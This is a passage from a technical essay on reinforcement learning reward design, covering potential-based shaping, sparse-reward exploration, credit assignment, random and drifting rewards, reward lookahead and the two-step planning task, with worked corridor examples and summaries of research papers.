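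The same subtraction applies to any fixed policy, so a policy that was nearly optimal before shaping is just as close to optimal afterwards. Terminal states, where an episode ends, must have a potential of zero. Otherwise the agent's return includes the potential of the terminal state it reaches, and it may learn to prefer the wrong one.

Ng and colleagues also show that any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, makes some suboptimal policy look best in some MDP. For a single known task, more changes are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies.

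### The corridor with a dense reward

One choice of potential is the optimal value function V⋆ itself. In a deterministic MDP, the shaped reward is then

R + γV⋆(s′) − V⋆(s) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

V⋆(s) is the largest Q⋆ value in state s, so the shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every other action. An agent that considers only the next reward now acts optimally everywhere. (If chance affects the next state, this holds for the average reward of an action, and a single outcome can mislead.)

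The next table shows some of the corridor's rewards without shaping, with shaping by φ = V⋆, and with shaping by a much cruder potential, the cell number divided by ten. Both potentials are zero at cell 10 because the episode ends there.

| Cell | Original, right | Original, left | φ = V⋆, right | φ = V⋆, left | φ = cell/10, right | φ = cell/10, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.043 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
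| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 | 0.01 | −0.17 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.190 | 0.10 | −0.18 |

With the crude potential, all eighteen transitions have a nonzero reward and half of these rewards are positive, so the reward density rises from 1/18 to 1/2. The optimal rule is still "go right", so someone watching an agent walk to the right can't tell which of the three rewards it learned from.

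Far-sightedness depends on the reward function too. Under the original reward, an agent in cell 1 goes right to reach a prize nine moves away. Under either shaped reward, going right also gives the best next reward. A policy that fits a sparse reward also fits dense ones that require no foresight, which undermines Xu and Rivera's hope that fitting a sparse reward would be evidence that a policy pursues distant goals. They could still prefer the sparse reward as the simpler description, since it has one nonzero entry and the shaped versions have nine or eighteen.

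### Whether shaping only moves the planning

One objection is that V⋆ is the solution to the problem. A designer who can write it down has already worked out how far every state is from the reward, so the designer has done the planning that the agent would otherwise do.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) supports the objection. It proves that a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates throughout training as one that receives none but starts with its Q-values raised by the potential. Under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. Shaping with V⋆ therefore amounts to giving the learner the optimal values before training begins.

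The objection is most convincing for the combination lock. With 20 binary entries and no discounting, V⋆ is 1 while every entry so far is correct and 0 after a mistake. Using V⋆ as the potential makes the shaped reward zero for a correct entry and −1 for the first wrong one. Each failure now identifies one wrong entry, so the learner opens the lock after at most 20 failures instead of hundreds of thousands, but only because the potential already encodes the combination.

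Even so, the designer of the lock didn't have to plan, because whoever sets a combination knows it. In other tasks, a designer can shape the reward while knowing much less than the solution. The crude potential in the corridor requires knowing only that the exit is at the high-numbered end. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from the distance to a goal or from the subgoals an agent has completed. Klassen describes one of their grid worlds, where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical moves, divided by 0.8. This is a rough estimate of V⋆ that can be calculated without finding a route.

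A potential can help even if it is wrong in places. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. They used the car's speed as the potential, although the car has to slow down each time it changes direction. The agent without shaping did not learn to solve the task reliably, and the only two versions that did used this potential, either unchanged or with a constant added.

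The objection is correct that information about a distant reward has to come from somewhere, and shaping with V⋆ doesn't explain where. But the objection is too strong if it relies on planning being the only possible source. It also doesn't affect the conclusion about behaviour, because the dense reward has the same optimal policies as the sparse one even if nobody has calculated it.

### Good potentials that fail

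Learning can be difficult even when the reward marks every optimal action. Müller and Kudenko used V⋆ as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, where the agent had to travel between opposite corners. When all Q-values started at −1 or at 1, the agent didn't settle on a good route within 100,000 training steps. When they started at zero, it found one quickly but took many more steps to perform steadily. When they started 0.01 away from zero, it found a good route quickly and performed steadily without that delay.

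In the corridor, low starting values can keep the agent stuck at the wall. Suppose all Q-values start at −1, and the agent replaces a value outright each time it tries an action. If it first tries "left" in cell 1, it hits the wall and receives −0.043. The new value of "left" is −0.043 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.943. This is better than the −1 for "right", so the agent tries "left" again. With repeated attempts, the value of "left" climbs towards −0.43, and only a random exploratory move will take the agent away from the wall. High starting values instead make the agent try every action, possibly many times, because an action's value falls when the agent tries it.

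The scale of the potential also matters. If the designer of the corridor uses the cell number without dividing by ten, leaving cell 9 through the exit gives a shaped reward of 1 − 9 = −8, while stepping back to cell 8 gives −1.8. The theorem guarantees that "go right" is still optimal in the long run, but an agent that considers only the next reward turns back at the exit. Müller and Kudenko derive that the potentials should lie between 0 and 1 when the goal reward is 1 and the starting values are zero.

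### Finding the reward for the first time

Without shaping, a learner has to come across the reward by itself. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this can fail. If every reward so far has been zero, all actions look equally good and the expected return is flat, so the learner has no slope to follow and acts at random. In a large environment, random actions almost never reach the reward, so the return stays flat and the learner does not improve.

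They call an environment sparse if an agent that chooses all actions with equal probability has almost no chance of receiving a reward. The reward may be far from the start, or nearby but available for only a few time steps. By this measure, the ordinary corridor is much less sparse than the version in which every move left sends the agent back to cell 1, although both have the same reward density.

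The best-known example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to Catacora Ocana and colleagues, DQN never scored above zero in 50 million frames of training, though it did very well in several other Atari games. By the time of their survey, general-purpose methods had reached about 11,000 points, roughly enough to finish the first level. That was more than double an amateur player's score but far below the human record of 1.3 million.

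PPO and similar methods improve a policy in small steps, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse. Potential-based shaping can't remove local optima, because it changes the expected return of every policy by the same constant. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, point out that an exploration bonus can remove them, but only by changing the task. In their example, a car starts on the higher of two valley floors and should drive over a peak to the lower one. A bonus for visiting varied positions removed the local optimum. The best policy for the new objective was still nearly optimal for the original task when the bonus had a moderate weight, but not when it had a large one.

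### How credit travels back

After the agent has found the reward, it still has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve credit. Q-learning, the method on which DQN builds, does this with one small update after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old value moves towards the new estimate r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

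In the corridor example, suppose all Q-values start at zero and α = 1. In the first episode, the agent wanders until it enters cell 10. Every update before that leaves the values at zero, and the final update sets the value of "right" in cell 9 to 1. In the second episode, when the agent steps from cell 8 to cell 9, it records 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "right" in cell 8. In the third, it records 0.81 for "right" in cell 7. By the end of the ninth episode, the value of "right" is correct in every cell, and an agent that picks the action with the highest value goes straight to the prize.

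Each update uses only the transition the agent has just experienced and the stored values for the next state, so no step involves a search. Over nine episodes, the agent learns the same function V⋆ that the designer needed in advance for perfect shaping.

The method is slow, however. With a more typical learning rate of 0.1, the first value to reach cell 1, after nine direct runs, is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is enough to break a tie in an exact table, but a neural network's errors would be much larger. An agent can learn faster by storing an episode and updating its transitions in reverse order. With α = 1, one successful episode is then enough to spread the reward through the whole corridor.

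### Density and difficulty

If difficulty depends on how likely random actions are to reach the reward, reward density should be a poor guide to it. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested this on the 25-tile grid from their worked example. They made four variants by disabling one, two, three and then four unrewarded transitions. In each variant, an agent moved at random for 200,000 steps, with episodes of at most 12, 13 or 14 steps. Disabling the transitions raised the reward density, but the agent reached the exit less often.

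Density rose by only about 4%, from 3/101 (0.0297) to 3/97 (0.0309). The researchers also chose which transitions to remove, and another choice could have had the opposite result. For example, disabling every move to the left in the corridor doubles the density from 1/18 to 1/9, and a random agent then reaches the prize in nine steps instead of 90. The experiment proves that density and ease of exploration can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

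Molinghen and Lenaerts propose that where rewards occur matters more than how many there are. They define a bottleneck as a smallest possible set of transitions that, if removed, would cut the starting states off from the goal. Every successful path must use at least one of these transitions. A bottleneck has "zero-incentive dynamics" if none of its transitions gives more than the base reward, so the agent must get through it without any sign that doing so was useful.

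By this definition the corridor has nine bottlenecks, one for each move to the right, and eight of them have zero-incentive dynamics. Yet random play gets through all of them fairly quickly. An unrewarded bottleneck makes a task hard only if random actions seldom get through it. The definition also leaves out some necessary steps. If every path must cross a river by one of ten transitions and later enter the exit by one of three, only the three count as a bottleneck, because the definition includes only sets of the smallest size.

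### Lasers, subgoals and delays

Their main experiments use the Laser Learning Environment, a grid world in which several agents must cooperate. Each agent can block laser beams of its own colour so that the others can pass, and it dies if it walks into a beam of another colour. The reward is +1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, −1 for a death, and 0 for getting past a laser.

Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five algorithms for four million steps on a map with four agents and three lasers, repeating each run with 16 random seeds. Two of the algorithms, MASER and HAVEN, did no better than VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' separate Q-values, even though breaking the task into subgoals should have given them an advantage. MASER chooses states with high expected returns as subgoals and rewards agents for reaching them. HAVEN trains a higher-level agent that assigns subgoals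 to the others.

The researchers suspect that both methods can recognise a subgoal only if reaching it is followed by a reward. When they added a potential-based bonus for each laser crossing, all five algorithms solved the map every time. This fits their explanation but doesn't confirm it, because VDN, which has no subgoals, also succeeded. The bonus may have made the task easy for any method.

They then varied how soon the bonus arrived. On a smaller map with two lasers, VDN received it either at once or one, two, three or four steps after each crossing, over 30 random seeds. The bonus paid out the same number of times in each version, so the density was constant. The agents learned better policies the sooner the bonus came, and those without a bonus learned much more slowly than those that received it at once. (The paper prints the shaping formula with s and s′ exchanged, which would turn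 the bonus into a penalty. The potential it defines gives a bonus only in the standard form.)

This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that delaying all rewards until the end of an episode leaves the effective horizon unchanged. The difference probably lies in the learning method. GORP adds up the rewards of whole episodes, so their timing doesn't affect it. VDN learns from single transitions, so each step of delay means credit has to pass back through one more transition.

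### Other features that affect learning

Catacora Ocana and colleagues searched the literature on methods that train a single agent and found nine features of an environment that make sparse rewards easier or harder to learn from.

| Feature | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resettability | Designers can choose the state in which an episode starts | A robot simulator |
| Reversibility | The agent can return to earlier states within an episode | Absent if the agent can jump off a cliff but not climb back |
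| Retracing steps | The agent has to revisit earlier states | Fetching a key and returning to a locked door |
| Partially ordered subtasks | The agent needs several skills, in any order | Several dead-end passages, each with its own challenge |
| Distractors | Things change visibly but have no bearing on the task | Leaves moving in a breeze |
| Stochastic dynamics | The same action in the same state can have different results | Sticky actions |
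| Action-prediction degeneracy | Different actions have exactly the same result | Pushing a rigid block into the ground |
| Deadly states | Some states end the episode early | Lava, enemies, long falls |
| Procedural generation | The layout changes between episodes but the aim doesn't | Varying geometry and lighting |

Designers can exploit some of these. If an environment is resettable and the designers know where the goal is, they can start the first episodes next to it, where random actions soon succeed, and move the start further away as the agent improves. In the corridor, the agent would start in cell 9, then cell 8, and so on, so credit would have to propagate back only one new step at a time.

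Other features of an environment cause problems for methods that otherwise work well. RND, which gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, was the first method of its kind to score about 11,000 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it does badly in environments that contain distractors or require the agent to retrace its steps. Partially ordered subtasks cause a different problem. An agent that has to learn both to swim and to climb may learn to swim first, then forget how while it practises climbing. Molinghen and Lenaerts see such subtasks and their unrewarded bottlenecks as the same phenomenon, and note that the survey offers a theoretical argument for the difficulty but no empirical test.

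All nine features concern the transitions, what the agent observes, or how much control the designers have. An environment can have any of them at any reward density.

### Learning from a single goal

Some methods learn from sparse feedback without shaped rewards or searching before they act. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, gave an agent one example of the state it should reach and no reward. Three of their tasks required a simulated robot arm to move a block into a bin, put a lid on a box, or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, the agent had to find its way through a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 75 million steps (600,000 episodes) of each robot task or in 40 million steps of the maze.

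The method trains two neural networks. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a possible future state. Training makes the two lists more alike if the agent reached that future state after taking the action, and less alike if the future state was paired with them at random. The similarity of the lists indicates how likely an action is to lead to a given state. When the agent collects data, it always chooses actions whose lists match the goal's.

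The agent can learn before it ever succeeds because, even when it fails to put the lid on the box, it can learn how to reach the states the arm passed through. Its first success came after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. By then, it had already learned to move the arm, then push objects, and then pick them up.

Liu and colleagues compared the single-goal agent with SAC, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC rarely reached the goals, whether they trained it on sparse or dense rewards. With dense rewards, it collected more reward as training went on, so it was learning to earn reward without solving the tasks. The single-goal agent also did better than a version that practised on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Single-goal exploration stopped working well when the researchers combined the two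 networks into one, but they couldn't explain why the method explores so effectively.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* that, under an assumption about what the training achieves, the agent in effect maximises a hidden dense reward, the similarity between each state it visits and the goal. At first nearly all states look similar to the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, their similarity falls, and unvisited states become more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the goal, similarity rises along the successful route and the agent begins to repeat it.

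To test this, they changed the learned representations in a maze of four rooms. When they gave a patch of one room the same representation as the goal, the agent was drawn to the patch and often detoured through it on the way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided the room and found another route.

They also built a version without neural networks for two small tasks, one of them the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. This version stored a short list of numbers for each state, chose actions by looking one step ahead with an exact model, and explored in the same way as the full method. When they replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of states, learning took about 100 times as many samples. This suggests that the method depends on the compact lists, through which an update for one state also affects others.

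So the single-goal agent produces its own dense signal, which partly serves as a potential but keeps changing as the agent learns. The signal isn't guaranteed to lead the agent toward the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues have no bound on how much experience the method needs, and they acknowledge that in the worst case it has to search every state. The result for combination locks also applies to this method, since the agent learns almost nothing from failures there. In the robot tasks, by contrast, an arm that has learned to push the block is closer to being able to lift it.

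The method has also worked for teams. *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) applied it to small battles from the video game *StarCraft II*, where the only feedback was whether the team won. In four of five settings, it won some battles while the two standard algorithms tested alongside it won none. In a separate comparison that included MASER, the single-goal team won about 60% of its battles after five million steps, and MASER won almost none.

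Molinghen and Lenaerts had concluded that no existing method could deal with unrewarded subgoals. The *StarCraft* result counts against such a general claim, because the agents learned useful manoeuvres before their first victory, without being rewarded for them. But the comparison wasn't quite even, because Nimonkar and colleagues specified the goal as a total enemy health of zero. Their agents could therefore learn from every battle that reduced the total, while agents using the other methods received only a reward of 1 for a win. Nimonkar and colleagues also didn't test their method on the laser maps, where an agent may have to stand still in a beam so that another can pass.

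## Random, noisy and changing rewards

In the examples so far, each transition has given the same reward every time, and someone chose that reward for a purpose. Rewards can also be random, but "random reward" can mean five different arrangements, which place very different demands on an agent.

| Kind of reward | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed random table | Someone rolls dice once to set the reward for each transition | Compare whole routes, as in any other MDP |
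| Noise around a fixed average | A slot machine pays out on half of all pulls | Treat each transition as if it paid its average |
| Reward unrelated to actions | A coin toss after every step decides the reward | Nothing, because every policy earns the same on average |
| Drifting averages | A fishing ground improves or declines from week to week | Keep its estimates up to date and change its choices to match |
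| New rewards at each stage | A courier gets a new address every morning | Find a new policy each time, and learn its surroundings beforehand |

### A fixed random table

Suppose an MDP has 1,000 states with four actions each, and someone draws a fixed reward for each of the 4,000 transitions uniformly between −1 and 1. An agent that knows these rewards faces an ordinary MDP with a dense reward.

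An agent that considers only the next reward takes the largest of four uniform draws between −1 and 1. On average, the largest draw lies four fifths of the way up that range, so the agent's expected reward is −1 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.6 in every state it enters for the first time. Random actions would earn zero on average, and no policy can earn more than 1 per step.

The agent usually can't earn close to 1 at every step, because a transition with a high reward may lead to a state with poor options. Pemantle (2009), in *Search cost for a nearly optimal path in a binary tree*, describes the reward on the best path when each step offers two new branches and no path returns to an earlier state. There are 2ⁿ paths of n steps, so as n grows, the best path's average reward approaches the value that a single path has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of reaching. The same calculation with four branches and uniform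 rewards gives about 0.82. The short-sighted agent averages 0.6, nearly three quarters of this. An agent that searches two steps ahead, makes both moves and then searches again averages 0.64.

Now suppose that one of the 4,000 transitions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give zero. A newly entered state has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the rewarded transition, so the short-sighted agent's expected reward there is 0.001. Over ten new states, its expected total is 0.01, compared with 6 under the random table. An agent that takes the shortest route to the rewarded transition gets at least 1 if the transition is within ten moves.

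Pemantle's model makes the comparison fairer because only the frequency of rewards varies. Each branch gives a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A short-sighted agent collects a reward whenever at least one of the two branches has one, so it averages 1 − (1 − p)² per step. Pemantle's equation gives the average reward on the best path.

| Share of branches that pay | Short-sighted agent, per step | Best path, per step | Short-sighted agent's share of the best |
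|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.067 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.165 | 1.2% |

As rewards become rarer, an agent that ignores the future misses a larger share of the reward it could have earned. This supports the link between sparse rewards and far-sighted behaviour, at least for rewards scattered at random.

The result can reverse over a very long run if the agent can return to earlier states. Suppose one action in each state leaves the agent where it is. With the random table, a short-sighted agent stops in the first state where staying put has the highest reward, and it receives 0.6 per step on average from then on. At least one of the 1,000 states almost certainly has a stay-put reward close to 1, but the agent doesn't look for it. With the sparse reward, if the rewarded transition is a stay-put action, an agent that breaks ties at random wanders until it finds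 that state and then receives 1 at every step. The short-sighted agent therefore eventually does better with the sparse reward, though this may take thousands of steps.

Rare rewards also make a good path harder to find. Pemantle counts how many rewards a program must inspect to find a path whose average is within ε of the best. If half the branches have rewards, the number is proportional to n/ε, where n is the length of the path. If fewer than half do, it is at least n times an exponential function of 1/√ε. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 multiplies the number by 100 in the first case and the exponent by ten in the second. In both cases, a search can get within ε of the best average with a limited depth that does not have to grow with n.

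Finding the exact optimum for the table of 4,000 rewards still takes computation over many steps. If the discount factor is 0.9 and all values start at zero, repeatedly applying the Bellman equation takes about 66 passes through the table to bring every value within 0.01 of its correct value. After that, the agent can store one action per state and stop computing.

A dense table of random rewards can require a deeper search than a single goal. Suppose one action pays 0.5 and leads to a state where both options pay 0.1. Another pays 0.2 and leads to a state where the options pay 0.9 and −0.9. The best totals are 0.6 and 1.1, so the second action is better. An agent that searches to depth one and averages random trials for the rest values the actions at 0.6 and 0.2, so it wrongly chooses the first. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a task with a single goal and no discounting never requires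 more than depth one by this measure.

### Noise around a fixed average

A slot machine's payout varies from one pull to the next, but its average stays the same. An agent that wants the highest expected total can ignore the variation if it knows the averages. Merlis, Baudry and Perchet (2024), in *The Value of Reward Lookahead in Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy in a task of fixed length as

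V = the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of d(s, a) × r(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s at a given step, and r(s, a) is the average reward for doing so. The formula does not include the spread of the reward.

The prize in the corridor could be 1,000 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and otherwise 0, instead of always being 1. The average would still be 1, so all the values in the corridor's table would stay the same, and "go right" would still be optimal. But the agent would receive nothing on almost every visit to cell 10. The agent can therefore receive rewards much less often without any change in how far ahead it must look.

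Learning is slower, however, because the agent has to estimate the averages. Suppose one action succeeds half the time and another 60% of the time. The standard formula for comparing two success rates, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 385

trials of each action. If the second rate is 55%, the number rises to about 1,560. In either case, the agent needs only one step of lookahead once it has the estimates, if the choice has no later consequences.

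This conclusion assumes that the agent aims only to maximize its average total reward and that it chooses before seeing what reward each option will give. A cautious agent might choose a guaranteed reward over a gamble with the same average.

### Seeing rewards in advance

Merlis and colleagues study agents that can see the actual rewards before they act. For example, a driver may see which roads are clear before turning, and a ride-sharing driver may know where the next few passengers are waiting.

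An agent chooses one of ten doors, each of which pays 1 on average. If it must choose blindly, its expected reward is 1, whatever the distribution. If every door always pays 1, seeing the rewards first makes no difference. If each door pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, an agent that can see the rewards first collects almost 2 on average. If each door pays 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise pays nothing, that agent collects 9.56 on average, because it takes the 100 whenever at least one door has it.

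Merlis and colleagues prove that, for fixed average rewards, advance information is most valuable when rewards are very large and very rare, which they call "long shots". Their near-worst case is a branching tree with long-shot rewards at the ends of its branches and an action that lets the agent wait at the root. An agent that sees all the rewards in advance waits until it can reach one just as it appears. An agent without this information has no reason to wait, and its average total reward can be smaller than the informed agent's by a factor close to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps.

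So rare rewards make foresight much more valuable here, but the foresight is about which rewards will appear. An agent in the corridor already knows where the prize is and how large it is on average.

Using such information can take a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning with Lookahead Information* (2024) explains that one approach is to treat the visible rewards as part of the state. If each reward is either present or absent, ten doors turn one state into 1,024, one for each combination of rewards. The paper derives an equation for the optimal value that avoids this expansion when the agent sees only the immediate rewards.

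*On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can see which states its next few actions would lead to. If the agent sees one step ahead, computing the best policy takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task. If it sees further, computing the best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead* (2026) proves that the problem is hard for two or more steps of lookahead at every fixed discount factor. The difficulty comes from chance in the transitions, and neither result depends on sparse rewards.

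### Rewards that actions cannot change

If the reward after every step depends only on a coin toss and the agent cannot affect the number of steps, every policy has the same expected total reward, so all policies are optimal and planning does not help.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose each step in the corridor also gives a reward of 0 or 1, decided by a coin toss, whatever the agent does. This averages 0.5 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that never leaves the corridor has an expected discounted return of 5. The optimal agent now avoids cell 10, because reaching it ends the episode and so stops the random rewards.

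Often only part of the reward is outside the agent's control. A delivery robot's earnings, for example, may depend on both its route and the weather. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) covers tasks in which some parts of the state change independently of the agent and the reward is the sum of two terms, one of which depends only on those parts. The paper proves that the Bellman equation for a fixed number of steps splits into two equations. One adds up the uncontrollable rewards and involves no choice. The other describes a smaller decision problem, and any policy that is optimal for it is also optimal for the full task.

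The uncontrollable part still slows learning. If a coin toss adds or subtracts 1 from the reward on every trial, an agent comparing success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 needs about 1,950 trials of each action to detect the difference, instead of 385.

Some training experiments seem to contradict the claim that a reward unrelated to actions favours no policy. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a language model's answers and rewards the correct ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) assigned the rewards at random instead. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, still rose by 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo models often did not improve.

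The random rewards carried no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have another source. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations and considers the question open:

- Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model. They argue that it amplifies habits the model already had, such as reasoning in the form of computer code.
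- *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had seen the test problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, its performance improved steadily with correct rewards but became unstable with random ones.
- A third account holds that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains, and that they depend on how strong the model was to begin with.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results depended heavily on whether a mathematics instruction accompanied the strings.

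These experiments don't conflict with the theory, which identifies the optimal policies but doesn't predict which policy a particular training method will produce. But they do show that a policy can improve during training even when the reward doesn't favour the improvement.

### Averages that drift

When average rewards change over time, an agent's stored values go out of date. A planner can adapt faster, as it could when the prize in the corridor moved. Psychologists have studied whether this advantage is worth the effort of planning.

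*When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) examines the "two-step task", a standard experiment for distinguishing planning from habit. In the paper's version, a participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other 30% of the time. There, the participant chooses one of two aliens, which may give them a piece of treasure. Each alien's probability of giving treasure drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

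The task distinguishes model-free learners, which repeat choices that led to a reward, from model-based learners, which use their knowledge of where the ships usually go. Suppose the first ship takes a participant to the planet where the second ship usually goes, and an alien there gives a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to take the first ship again, while a model-based learner becomes more likely to take the second.

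Model-based choice in this task is a short form of decision-time planning. For each ship, the agent multiplies the probability of reaching each planet by the value of the best alien there and adds the results. It then compares the totals for the two ships.

Kool and colleagues simulated agents that mixed model-free and model-based strategies, with a weight w ranging from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based). Across a wide range of learning rates and degrees of randomness in choice, agents with a higher w earned almost no more reward. The researchers identified five features that kept planning from increasing reward and changed all of them in a new version of the task.

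| Feature | Original task | New task | Why the original feature made planning less useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of rewards | 25% to 75% chance of winning | −4 to +5 points | The options were too similar for the choice to matter much |
| Speed of drift | About 5% of the range per trial | About 22% of the range per trial | Model-free learning could keep up |
| Transitions | 70% to one planet, 30% to the other | Always the same planet | A planned choice often led to the wrong planet |
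| Choices on the planet | Two aliens | One alien | Both planets were likely to have a good option |
| Outcome | Treasure or nothing | A number of points | A single win or loss revealed little about the average |

The new task also has two pairs of ships, and each trial begins with one pair. In each pair, one ship flies to the red planet and the other to the purple planet. Suppose the red planet has been giving 4 points and the purple one 2, and the agent has learned these values for both pairs. It takes the first pair's ship to the red planet and loses 2 points. With a learning rate of 0.5, the red planet's value falls from 4 to 1. If the next trial begins with the second pair, a model-based agent goes to the purple planet. A purely model-free agent has lowered only the value of the ship it took, so it takes the second pair's ship to the red planet.

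In simulations with win-or-nothing rewards and a probability of winning that could range from 0 to 1, planning had the largest advantage when that probability changed by about 0.2 per trial. The advantage shrank with much faster drift, presumably because what the agent had just learned was already out of date. Planning also earned almost no extra reward in a variant by Dezfouli and Balleine, even though each alien's probability of giving a reward can switch suddenly between 70% and 20% from one trial to the next.

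Kool and colleagues simulated all 32 combinations of the five changes. Each change had a small effect by itself, but together they strengthened the relationship between planning and reward by a factor of about 230.

They then tested the two versions on people recruited online, with 125 trials each. After exclusions, they analysed data from 381 participants. The median w was 0.27 in the original task and 0.48 in the new one. In the new task, participants with a higher w earned more, with a correlation of 0.55. In the original, the correlation was 0.10, which was not statistically significant. A line fitted to the new task's results put the reward at 0.58 points per trial for a purely model-free participant and 1.25 for a purely model-based one. (The paper calls this a 215% increase, but 1.25 is about 215% of 0.58, so the increase is about 115%.)

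The correlation doesn't prove that planning caused the higher earnings, because the researchers estimated each person's w from their choices rather than assigning it. More attentive participants may have planned more and also made fewer mistakes. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of drift, because the new version changed all five features. Kool and colleagues mention that people may have planned more in response to the reliable transitions or the negative rewards, without judging whether planning was worth the effort.

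The simulations are the better evidence that the value of planning depends on the task's design, because they vary w directly. In both versions, choosing a ship brings no reward and the reward comes on the planet, so a longer delay before the reward can't explain the difference. Planning helps when an agent can learn about a change in one place and use the information in another.

Even then, the agent may not need an elaborate search. In the new task, it could remember the last reward from each planet and take the ship that flies to the planet with the larger one. Kool and colleagues would count this as model-based because it uses knowledge of where the ships go, but it only requires comparing two numbers.

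Later researchers have adopted parts of the new design. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, a study of brain activity during planning, combines reliable transitions with rewards that drift fast enough for model-based and model-free predictions to differ often. *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* uses rewards from −4 to +5 points but keeps two aliens on each planet and sends ships to the less likely planet 20% of the time. According to Kool and colleagues' analysis, these last two features reduce the benefit of planning, so a low w in such a task may mean only that planning added little reward.

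### New rewards at each stage

*Sparse reward processes* (Dimitrakakis, 2012) models problems in which the rewards can change but the environment's transition rules stay the same, as when a courier works in one city but receives a new address each morning. It treats such a problem as a game between an agent and an opponent, played over many stages. At the start of each stage, the opponent chooses a payoff function and reveals it to the agent. The agent then chooses a policy and follows it until the stage ends. Its regret is the difference between the best expected payoff in each stage and the expected payoff of the policy it chose, summed over all stages.

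Rewards in this model are sparse in two senses. The total reward available in each stage is limited, so large rewards can't be everywhere. An opponent trying to hurt the agent will also concentrate the reward on a few sequences of states where the agent is likely to do badly.

If the agent knows the transition rules, it can treat each stage separately, finding the best policy for the current reward function and ignoring later stages. In principle, it could look that policy up instead of computing it. With 1,000 states and a reward in exactly one of them, it would need 1,000 stored policies. If any combination of states could give a reward of 1, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible reward functions, and the only practical option would be to compute a policy after seeing the reward function. The case for planning therefore comes from the variety of possible rewards. Restricting each stage to a single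 goal makes the reward sparser, but it also makes the policies easier to store.

An agent that doesn't know the transition rules has a reason to explore more than the current stage requires. For example, ten unmarked buttons might lead to ten different rooms. The first stage pays nothing. In the second, the opponent names one room that pays 1, and the agent can press only one button. An agent that tried no buttons in the first stage has a 10% chance of choosing the right one. If it tried five, its chance is 60% when the opponent picks the room at random and 20% when the opponent deliberately picks a room the agent hasn't seen. If it tried nine, it can work out where the tenth leads, so it always succeeds.

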